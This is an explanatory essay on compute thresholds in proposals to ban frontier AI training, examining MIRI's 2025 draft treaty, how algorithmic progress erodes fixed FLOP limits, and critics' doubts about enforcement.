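# Algorithmic progress and compute-based bans on frontier AI

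## How compute limits work and why better algorithms weaken them

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the amount of arithmetic a developer may use to train an AI model. Most proposals to halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) rely on such a ceiling, because governments can count arithmetic far more reliably than they can measure a model's abilities. One of the more detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international stop to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less arithmetic, so a fixed ceiling that prevents developers from building dangerous systems this year may permit those systems a few years later.

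### What training compute is

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model's output fits the data better. Each adjustment takes a huge number of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

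This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has covered. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 1,000 such chips would take a little over five weeks to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

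A developer can calculate a training run's total compute before it starts. The model's architecture determines how many operations each piece of data requires, and the developer knows how much data it plans to use. For transformers, the design behind today's language models, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two of the six compute the model's prediction, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies do this calculation anyway, because the cost of the run depends on it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price they describe as optimistic.

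There is less agreement about which compute to count. The EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, the first large run. They argued that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute, and that nobody could sensibly re-measure every modified version of a model. Their position was fair in 2024, but it looks weaker now that frontier developers rely heavily on post-training, the further training (much of it reinforcement learning) that turns a raw model into a capable one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds too little public data on post-training compute even to estimate how fast it is growing. Leaving post-training out of the total is a nuisance for a reporting rule, but it would create a loophole in a ban, since a developer could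 stop pre-training just under the limit and call the rest of the training post-training.

### Why regulators count operations

Regulators care about a model's capabilities because of the harm they make possible. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limits on capability would be better than limits on operations. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI worries that a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. A limit on operations applies before the model exists.

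Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an inspector who knows how many chips ran, of what type and for how long, can calculate an upper bound on the total without seeing the developer's code or data. This matters more for a treaty between rival states than for a domestic law, because no government will let a rival's inspectors examine its best models.

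Training compute is linked to capability, but only loosely. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, or the size of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because each step in that chain is imperfect. For instance, capabilities can arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some specialised models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, need so little compute that no practical limit on general-purpose training would cover them.

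Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it ends up with a worse model. This is true for a given architecture and training algorithm. They acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but class this as "natural progress" rather than circumvention. The distinction makes sense for a law that uses the threshold to decide which models to examine. It matters little if the threshold is meant to keep a capability from existing, because the capability gets developed whether or not anyone set out to circumvent the threshold.

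### Duties and prohibitions

So far, laws that use compute thresholds have imposed duties on developers whose models exceed them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure to define frontier models, whose developers must publish safety information. The EU AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to July 2026, also requires the Commission to amend that number when algorithmic improvements make it necessary.

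A developer who crosses one of these thresholds has to notify someone, test the model, secure it and report incidents. A ban forbids crossing the threshold at all. This relies much more heavily on the same crude measure, and most of the researchers who made the case for compute thresholds warned against that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* holds that they should not "directly feed into high-stakes decisions". Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They would use compute to pick out models for scrutiny, then use capability tests to decide what happens next. MIRI's case for going further depends on its view of the stakes, and it argues that if capability tests might come too late, compute is the only measure left.

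The two uses also call for different responses when algorithms improve. If a threshold only selects models for scrutiny, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given amount of compute now yields a more capable model. But they can also justify raising it, since more small firms can now build models that fall under the rules, and each one takes up the regulator's time. In the EU, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold and the Commission had still not committed to a change. The rules became enforceable that August (Euronews,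 *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the consolidated text from the week before still set the threshold at 10^25.

If a ban aims to keep a given capability out of reach, better algorithms are a reason only to lower its compute limit. Europe's experience is a mild warning that this may not happen even when the law allows it. The law there included a power to change the limit, written expressly with algorithmic improvements in mind, but two years later no one had changed it.

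### The curve that moves left

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. Imagine a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. With one fixed method, more compute buys more capability, so the curve climbs to the right. Now somebody finds a better method. Each level of capability takes less compute than it did, and the whole curve slides to the left. Epoch AI calls the size of the slide the compute efficiency gain, and researchers use it to define effective compute:

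effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

With a gain of 10, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what once took 10^25. An inspector counting operations still finds 10^24.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two consequences of such a shift. More people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and anyone with a fixed budget gets a better model than before (the performance effect). In an open market, the biggest spenders benefit from both, so they stay ahead and encounter dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. An effective compute limit would remove most of that head start. The richest laboratory would be held to the same number of operations as any other group able to pay for a run of that size, so a new method would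 bring all of them to roughly the same level of capability.

Cheaper hardware lets more people afford 10^24 operations, which is a problem for enforcement, but only better methods change what those operations can produce and therefore what the limit permits. Pilz and colleagues combine the two because they are interested in cost, which falls for both reasons. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

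The gains come partly from new architectures, which can learn more from the same number of operations, as the transformer did when it replaced an older design, the LSTM. Better optimizers, the procedures that set how much each parameter changes at each step, reach the same loss in fewer steps. Data matters at least as much. Developers once trained on barely filtered web text and now use heavily processed, often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI suspects, in an essay on the subject, that most of the recent gain comes from this change, which would make "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer.

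Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the training compute needed in a single step. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Techniques applied after pre-training can also improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

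The sliding curve simplifies by treating the gain as the same at every scale. Some methods may instead make the curve steeper, so that they help much more in very large runs than in small ones. A gain measured at the largest laboratories would then overstate what a developer could achieve under a low limit.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates them. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Researchers can measure it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the highest capability reachable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it involves a comparison with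 training runs that nobody carried out, such as a vast run using the methods of 2012.

The two rates can differ. Followers have advantages over the leader because they can train on its outputs, know the goal is reachable, and may know roughly how the leader got there. But extra compute may bring smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, in which case better algorithms would matter more there.

For a ban, the catch-up rate is the first to watch. MIRI would set its limit below the compute used for today's frontier models, so the immediate question is how soon developers could match those models within the limit. Frontier progress matters later, when a developer working under the limit tries to build something more capable than any model made before the halt. That developer would have fewer of a follower's advantages, because there would be no stronger model to copy and no proof that it can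 be done. A fast catch-up rate is therefore good evidence that a fixed limit will soon allow the equivalent of today's best systems, but weaker evidence about how soon it would allow superintelligence.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a capability needs C₀ operations today and the law forbids runs above C. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years the capability needs C₀/g^t. It fits under the limit once that figure has fallen to C, which gives

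t = ln(C₀/C) / ln(g)

Take a capability that needs a hundred times more compute than the limit allows, with requirements falling threefold a year. Then t = ln(100)/ln(3) = 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60 and beyond, and the answer moves a good deal with them:

| Gap between requirement and limit | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
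| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, so each tenfold cut in the limit adds the same amount of time, however low the limit already is. That is about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year and under seven months if they improve sixtyfold. A regulator can also lower the limit continuously. If it falls by a factor of h each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) − ln(h), and the capability stays permanently out of reach only if h is at least as large as g.

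The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and beat the older one on tests. The trend line fitted to many models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies that matching the older model with that much less compute should have taken 7.1 months. This is only one pair, chosen partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency, so it is little more than a sanity check on the fast estimate.

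The formula assumes that g is constant, as does much of the research that estimates it. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) models progress as a steady exponential trend. A halt might break that trend by depriving researchers of compute for experiments or by restricting the research itself, in which case the table would be too pessimistic. The other input, C₀, is even less certain. It can at least be estimated for a capability that some model already has, but MIRI's own position is that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so nobody can say how wide the initial gap is.

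## MIRI's answer: low limits that can be lowered further

MIRI takes this ignorance as a reason to set the limit low. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where a driver with almost no idea how far away the edge is should brake hard. Its proposed limit is lower than the compute used to train many models already in use, and an international body could lower it further as algorithms improve.

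### A ceiling that falls

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed this idea before MIRI drafted its treaty. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), that six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and keep lowering the cap in later years to make up for better training algorithms.

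Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling and did not say who would lower it. At the time, he proposed lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved rather than stopping research on them.

A treaty text from outside MIRI followed the same year. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and safety regulation for those above 10^21. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds. Miotti states plainly in a summary of the treaty that the thresholds will have to come down as algorithms improve, but the treaty article requires states only to hold the review. An international agency, which the parties had yet to negotiate, would adjust the thresholds and could lift the ban if it found convincing evidence that superintelligence could be built safely.

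This text was in one respect harsher than anything MIRI has since drafted, because it would have banned possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so continuing to run it would have been banned.

MIRI adopted the same figure of 10^24 two years later, but algorithms had improved by then, which made it a looser limit. If governments had signed Miotti's treaty in 2023 and cut the limit threefold a year, in line with the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, the limit would have been about 1.1 × 10^23 by late 2025. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre also proposes letting an international agency adjust the limits to compensate for better algorithms.

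### Limits on chips

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They suggest international monitoring of anyone who holds more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book, explains why governments could enforce limits on hardware. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Most come from the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which depends on a machine the size of a school bus that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Copying this supply chain would probably take over a decade. Each chip also draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city.

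Even a site inside a mountain would need fuel or power lines. The diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, the American military bunker in Colorado, could probably power around 10,000 of the most advanced chips, burning roughly a tanker truck of fuel a day. Powering 200,000 chips would take about twenty trucks a day.

This is a good argument about large sites, but it depends on training a cutting-edge model continuing to take more than 100,000 chips, a condition the book's supplement states. Running nine chips doesn't require a tanker truck. The book's limit is so much lower because its authors expect the condition to fail if research continues. *Why a research ban?*, another of the book's supplements, warns that if powerful AI ever becomes trainable on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and would fail sooner.

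All this material is openly tentative. The book's website has a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

### The November 2025 draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team then published its own detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, which other states would join. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body headed by a Director-General would track chips, oversee training and test models.

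The draft contains four main limits:

| Limit | What it covers | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | Any training run | Above this, developers need approval and accept monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (Strict Post-training Threshold) | Further training of existing models | Ban above this | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | Any training run | Ban above this | 2 years |
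| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or one network | Larger clusters only at declared, monitored sites | n/a |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025, so sixteen cost roughly $500,000. At half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Sixteen would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over a week and 10^24 in about two years. A well-funded university laboratory with a cluster of this size could train small models without telling anyone, but it would have to keep a single job going without a stop for the full two years to break the ban.

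A developer must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, some of them above the Strict Threshold, for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

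Scher and colleagues include data curation and generation among the methods used to create frontier models. Much recent progress may come from better data, so a treaty that overlooked data would have a large gap. MIRI claims only that the agreement would limit improvements in data "to some extent". Developers can save time by calculating with less precise numbers. To prevent them from lowering their compute count this way, the draft treaty counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

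The draft limits post-training separately because people would keep the models they already have. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty couldn't recall those copies, but it might stop people from improving them much. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and bans runs above 10^23 FLOP. Read literally, this limit applies to each run separately, so a developer could ask to do a second run after the first, and inspectors would have to use their power to refuse.

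States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit and move it to a declared site, unless it was already somewhere inspectors could monitor. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. To stop anyone from assembling a large cluster out of small ones, the definition of a cluster also covers chips in separate places that work together over a network.

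Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of sixteen chips. At that scale the treaty would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and informers, because the satellites and power lines the book mentions would be of no use.

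### Why the limit lies below existing models

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the treaty would allow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not think even the much larger frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the way it worries about, so it has to explain why it would ban smaller ones.

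MIRI proposes a low limit partly because nobody can calculate a safe figure. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but predicting a real ability from loss requires a test that tracks that ability well, and such tests are notoriously hard to design. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks that if a halt managed to freeze both, forecasters might make solid predictions and negotiators could set the limit with more confidence. Until then, it prefers to err on the low side.

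MIRI imagined that the treaty would take effect one to two years after publication, and developers would keep improving their methods in the meantime. Even at the slower rate, with compute requirements falling threefold a year, a fourfold margin lasts about 1.3 years, so a treaty that took the full two years would start with a limit that already permitted models somewhat better than R1.

The actual margin was smaller than that, because algorithmic progress counts from a model's release, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, ten months before MIRI published the draft. At threefold progress a year from that release, the margin ran out in the spring of 2026. At MIRI's own faster estimate of sixtyfold a year, it would have lasted four months and run out well before the draft was published.

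A limit that lets developers match R1 may still achieve the aim MIRI cares about most, which is to stop superintelligence. MIRI distinguishes this from the aim of stopping anyone from training a model better than those that exist when the treaty begins, which would suit somebody worried about jobs. The limit would no longer provide the precaution of keeping developers below the frontier, which MIRI wants because it does not know how far above the frontier the danger starts.

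The draft allows negotiators to change the numbers before signing, so 10^24 is best read as what a cautious negotiator would have picked in late 2025. By the same reasoning, the figure should have fallen since then, but MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 still gives 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and sixteen H100s. Keeping the original margin over those six months would have meant cutting the Strict Threshold to about 6 × 10^23 if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, or 1.3 × 10^23 if it were sixtyfold. The *Summary* is a short account of the 2025 document, so MIRI may have repeated the numbers without reconsidering them. Still, a government that adopted the text unchanged today would get a weaker treaty than the one MIRI designed.

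### How the limits would come down

Arms control offers few precedents for repeatedly lowering a limit. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships so far below existing fleets that the signatories had to scrap dozens of capital ships. Both are precedents for a numerical cap, and the naval treaty is also a precedent for setting one below what states already have. But a kiloton does the same damage in any year, so nobody had to keep lowering the 1974 figure. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to what MIRI needs, because its rules make technical changes easier to adopt than amendments.

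Under the draft, the process would start with the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Technical Body can test the resulting models to learn what level of capability a given amount of compute now produces. Since these runs may use only approved techniques, that level should stay fairly constant from year to year. If it rises, someone has either used a new method without the inspectors noticing or got better results from the approved ones than expected. The Technical Body would also look for new ways of getting more capability out of old models, such as better prompting.

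If the tests reveal, say, a fivefold improvement and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research without anyone's approval. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus, which either the United States or China can block. For less urgent changes, the Technical Body proposes a new figure, which either country can veto.

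Thirty days is fast enough to keep up with steady progress. The compute needed for a given capability would fall in that time by about 9% at the threefold rate and about 29% at the sixtyfold rate. Training would add little delay, since a thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. The treaty's review conferences come only every three years, by which time threefold progress would have multiplied the value of each operation by 27. The Director-General would therefore have to make most of the adjustments.

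It is less clear that the Director-General would know when to act. A group with a forbidden method has strong reasons to hide it from inspectors, and would use it in a run below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report. Scher and colleagues claim only that monitoring would keep the Technical Body "(somewhat) up to date" on progress that happens despite the ban. To learn about progress that monitoring misses, it would rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers.

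The veto is a more awkward problem. The consensus rule would protect the limits against short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it would also protect them against cuts. While algorithms are improving, an unchanged limit becomes less strict in effect. If the Director-General cut the Strict Threshold to 2 × 10^23 and China objected, the limit would return to 10^24 a month later. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Miotti chose the opposite default, in which the limit would fall every year unless both countries agreed to hold it.

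A country that lost this argument could still lower the limit in practice. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, and either side may withhold it. If the United States thought 10^24 had become too dangerous and China would not agree to lower it, American inspectors could stop approving runs above whatever level the United States thought safe. Either country can therefore reduce the effective limit on its own by up to a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, but doing so would strain the treaty, since the other side could retaliate by refusing harmless runs.

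This makes the upper limit more adaptable than the formal procedure suggests, but it doesn't help below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval. Both countries would have to agree to lower the Monitored Threshold, and probably the sixteen-chip limit too, because a cluster of that size can reach 10^22 FLOP unobserved in a week. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next step. They chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters become less and less feasible to find, so these cuts would be the hardest to enforce as well as the hardest to agree on.

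### Why MIRI would not rely on limits alone

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay relied on the compute ceiling alone to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues no longer believe that is enough. They argue that AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so a treaty that restricts only one would let AI keep improving through the other. They give three reasons for also banning research that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to train or more capable.

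The first is what they call "the fast grind of algorithmic progress". If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors have to find to enforce the limit. If the limit started at sixteen H100s, inspectors would be looking for single chips after about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

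Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A comparable invention during a halt might come with little warning. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, and a 7.2-fold gain would make that equivalent to 3.6 × 10^24, close to what DeepSeek used for R1. An owner who didn't report the run would break the rule about reporting runs above 10^22 FLOP but would stay within both the cluster limit and the Strict Threshold. The Director-General could lower the threshold the day the invention became known, but that would not help inspectors find the chips. One invention from 2017 is little evidence of how often to expect another, but a few would be enough to undermine a halt that has to last for decades.

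Their remaining worry is that an approach other than deep learning, such as brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms or older, rule-based AI, might succeed with far less compute. No compute limit would offer much protection if one did. As evidence that much more efficient methods exist, they point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do. This shows that such methods are possible, but not how soon anyone will find them.

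The research ban would also make the compute limit more effective. MIRI notes that training compute tracks capability better when research is restricted, and each cut in the limit would then gain more time.

### What MIRI is betting on

MIRI describes its two main thresholds as gambles. The Strict Threshold is a gamble that nobody can train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that existed before the treaty. The Monitored Threshold is a gamble that nobody can do it with 10^22 FLOP using methods that researchers develop illegally afterwards.

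The 10^24 FLOP limit looks low enough to prevent superintelligence, at least when the treaty starts. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times the limit, and did not produce superintelligence. A much smaller run with the same methods is very unlikely to do so. The same will be true whenever the treaty starts, provided no one has already built superintelligence or is hiding a much better method.

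A critic could use the same fact to argue that, since runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP have caused no catastrophe, the treaty should allow them, or at least set a limit closer to them than 10^24. MIRI's best reply is that the gap between the limit and the frontier leaves room for algorithmic progress made before the treaty takes effect and for any research that continues in secret.

The bet on 10^22 is much harder to judge, because nobody has any experience of how fast clandestine AI research moves. The largest runs of 2025 used 50,000 times as much compute. An illegal group would have to make up more than that difference with better methods alone, relying on small experiments and working without open collaboration. MIRI adds that large secret clusters would remain a danger in any case, since their owners would ignore the thresholds.

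The draft also contains an implicit third bet. MIRI's two stated gambles concern the compute used to train a model, but people would keep existing models, including some trained with over 10^26 FLOP. With the inspectors' approval, a developer could legally add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training to one of these. Anyone could, without approval, add up to 10^22 FLOP to a model with downloadable weights. An existing model is a far better starting point than an untrained network. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement. They set the post-training limit ten times lower than the limit for new models, but they give no argument that a tenfold reduction is enough.

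This is also why they think governments cannot put off a pause. Once someone has trained a model that can do harm just by running, or that can automate much of AI research, it is too late to limit training, and inspectors would have to monitor what every copy is used for. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, and they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would leave in use whatever models developers had trained by then.

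## The case that compute limits cannot hold for long

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Many people who share its fear of AI doubt that a compute limit would work for nearly that long. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

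The simplest complaint is that a compute limit measures the wrong thing. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the language model developer Cohere, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She was criticizing American and European reporting rules, not a ban. But if compute is too poor a guide for deciding who must file a report, it is presumably worse for deciding what is illegal.

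Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are of model size, but training a small model can take a lot of compute if its developer uses enough data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore took about five times as much compute, though it is more than twenty times as large. The example is still awkward for MIRI, because its Strict Threshold would have banned Falcon and allowed Llama, the better model.

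Hooker also lists improvements that add little or nothing to the training compute an inspector would find in a developer's records. A developer can have a model reason in steps, generate many answers and keep the best, or look things up in a database. A user can paste whole books into a model that accepts long inputs, which matters if the books are about dangerous biology.

It can be unclear which operations count toward a threshold. Some models consist of many "experts", only a few of which work on any given input, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to count the training of all of them. The count is also unclear when developers average several models together or take over a model that somebody else has partly trained. President Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which a developer could avoid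 by keeping the biological share of the data below half. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of her argument written for policymakers, warns that developers may put their effort into gaming the threshold instead of reducing risk.

MIRI's draft avoids the biology loophole by applying the same limits to every kind of model and granting exceptions individually. To address the other problems, Scher and colleagues propose a research ban. Better data, better training methods and new architectures all come from research, so if the ban stopped progress on them, compute would be the main factor that could still change.

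This reply does not cover gains made after training. Anyone with a copy of a model can generate more answers with it or connect it to a search engine, even under the research ban. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker expects much of the coming progress to come from such gains, along with synthetic data and better interfaces. The reply also makes the compute limit depend on the research ban, which is the harder of the two to enforce.

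Hooker also argues that nobody can justify any particular compute limit. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute over ten orders of magnitude, while others have improved erratically. MIRI accepts most of this but concludes that the limit should be low, whereas Hooker concludes that a fixed limit is the wrong tool. Which conclusion is better depends mostly on how bad it would be to set the limit too high. If the limit only triggers a reporting rule, a dangerous model could go unreported, whereas MIRI thinks that setting its proposed limit too high could kill everyone.

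### From data centres to laptops

Even if a compute limit measures the right thing, its enforcers have to watch every machine that could break it, and the number of such machines grows. The price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay in favour of chip controls. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.3 a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $69,000 after five years and under $1,000 after eight. Making chips ten times more expensive would delay this decline by only about a year and a half.

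*Pause For Thought* argues that once algorithmic progress lets people train dangerous AI on any computer, governments must ban computing altogether, restrict it to older and older machines, or accept that somebody will build the AI. Alexander adds that a halt might still provide a few decades of delay first.

Critics of an indefinite pause have argued since 2023 that only something close to a global police state could make it last. Inspectors can visit data centres, but a government would have to look inside people's homes to know what a billion laptops are computing. Researchers can also test many ideas on a few chips, so stopping algorithmic progress might require controlling what people study and publish. Every country would have to join despite a strong incentive to stay out. Most governments would like a worldwide minimum tax on capital, but tax havens profit from staying out, and a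 country that secretly built powerful AI might profit far more.

A body that decides which computations are lawful has power over much of the economy, and a future government could use that power to keep itself in office. Comparisons with nuclear inspection offer limited reassurance. Uranium is useful for bombs and for generating electricity, and inspectors can control it without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many lawful uses, which inspectors would have to distinguish from unlawful ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the related argument that a general-purpose technology differs too much from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy.

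Existing controls give some support to the view that compute limits cannot hold for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that chip smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China, and rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. But American export controls work against the wishes of Chinese buyers and, to some extent, their government. A treaty that both countries wanted would face fewer determined smugglers.

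Alexander's 2026 essay defends Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI down. Lawfare describes the plan as a policy roadmap by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and many co-authors, in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require the same of drug factories and pharmacies. Those rules annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and few people would call them dystopian.

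He also addresses the possibility of training AI on laptops. Plan A estimates that a developer would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. No state could do that secretly. The largest training run so far on chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer hardware. At current growth rates, world production of consumer hardware would reach about twice its present level in the mid-2030s. If that seemed likely to happen, governments could cap sales or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

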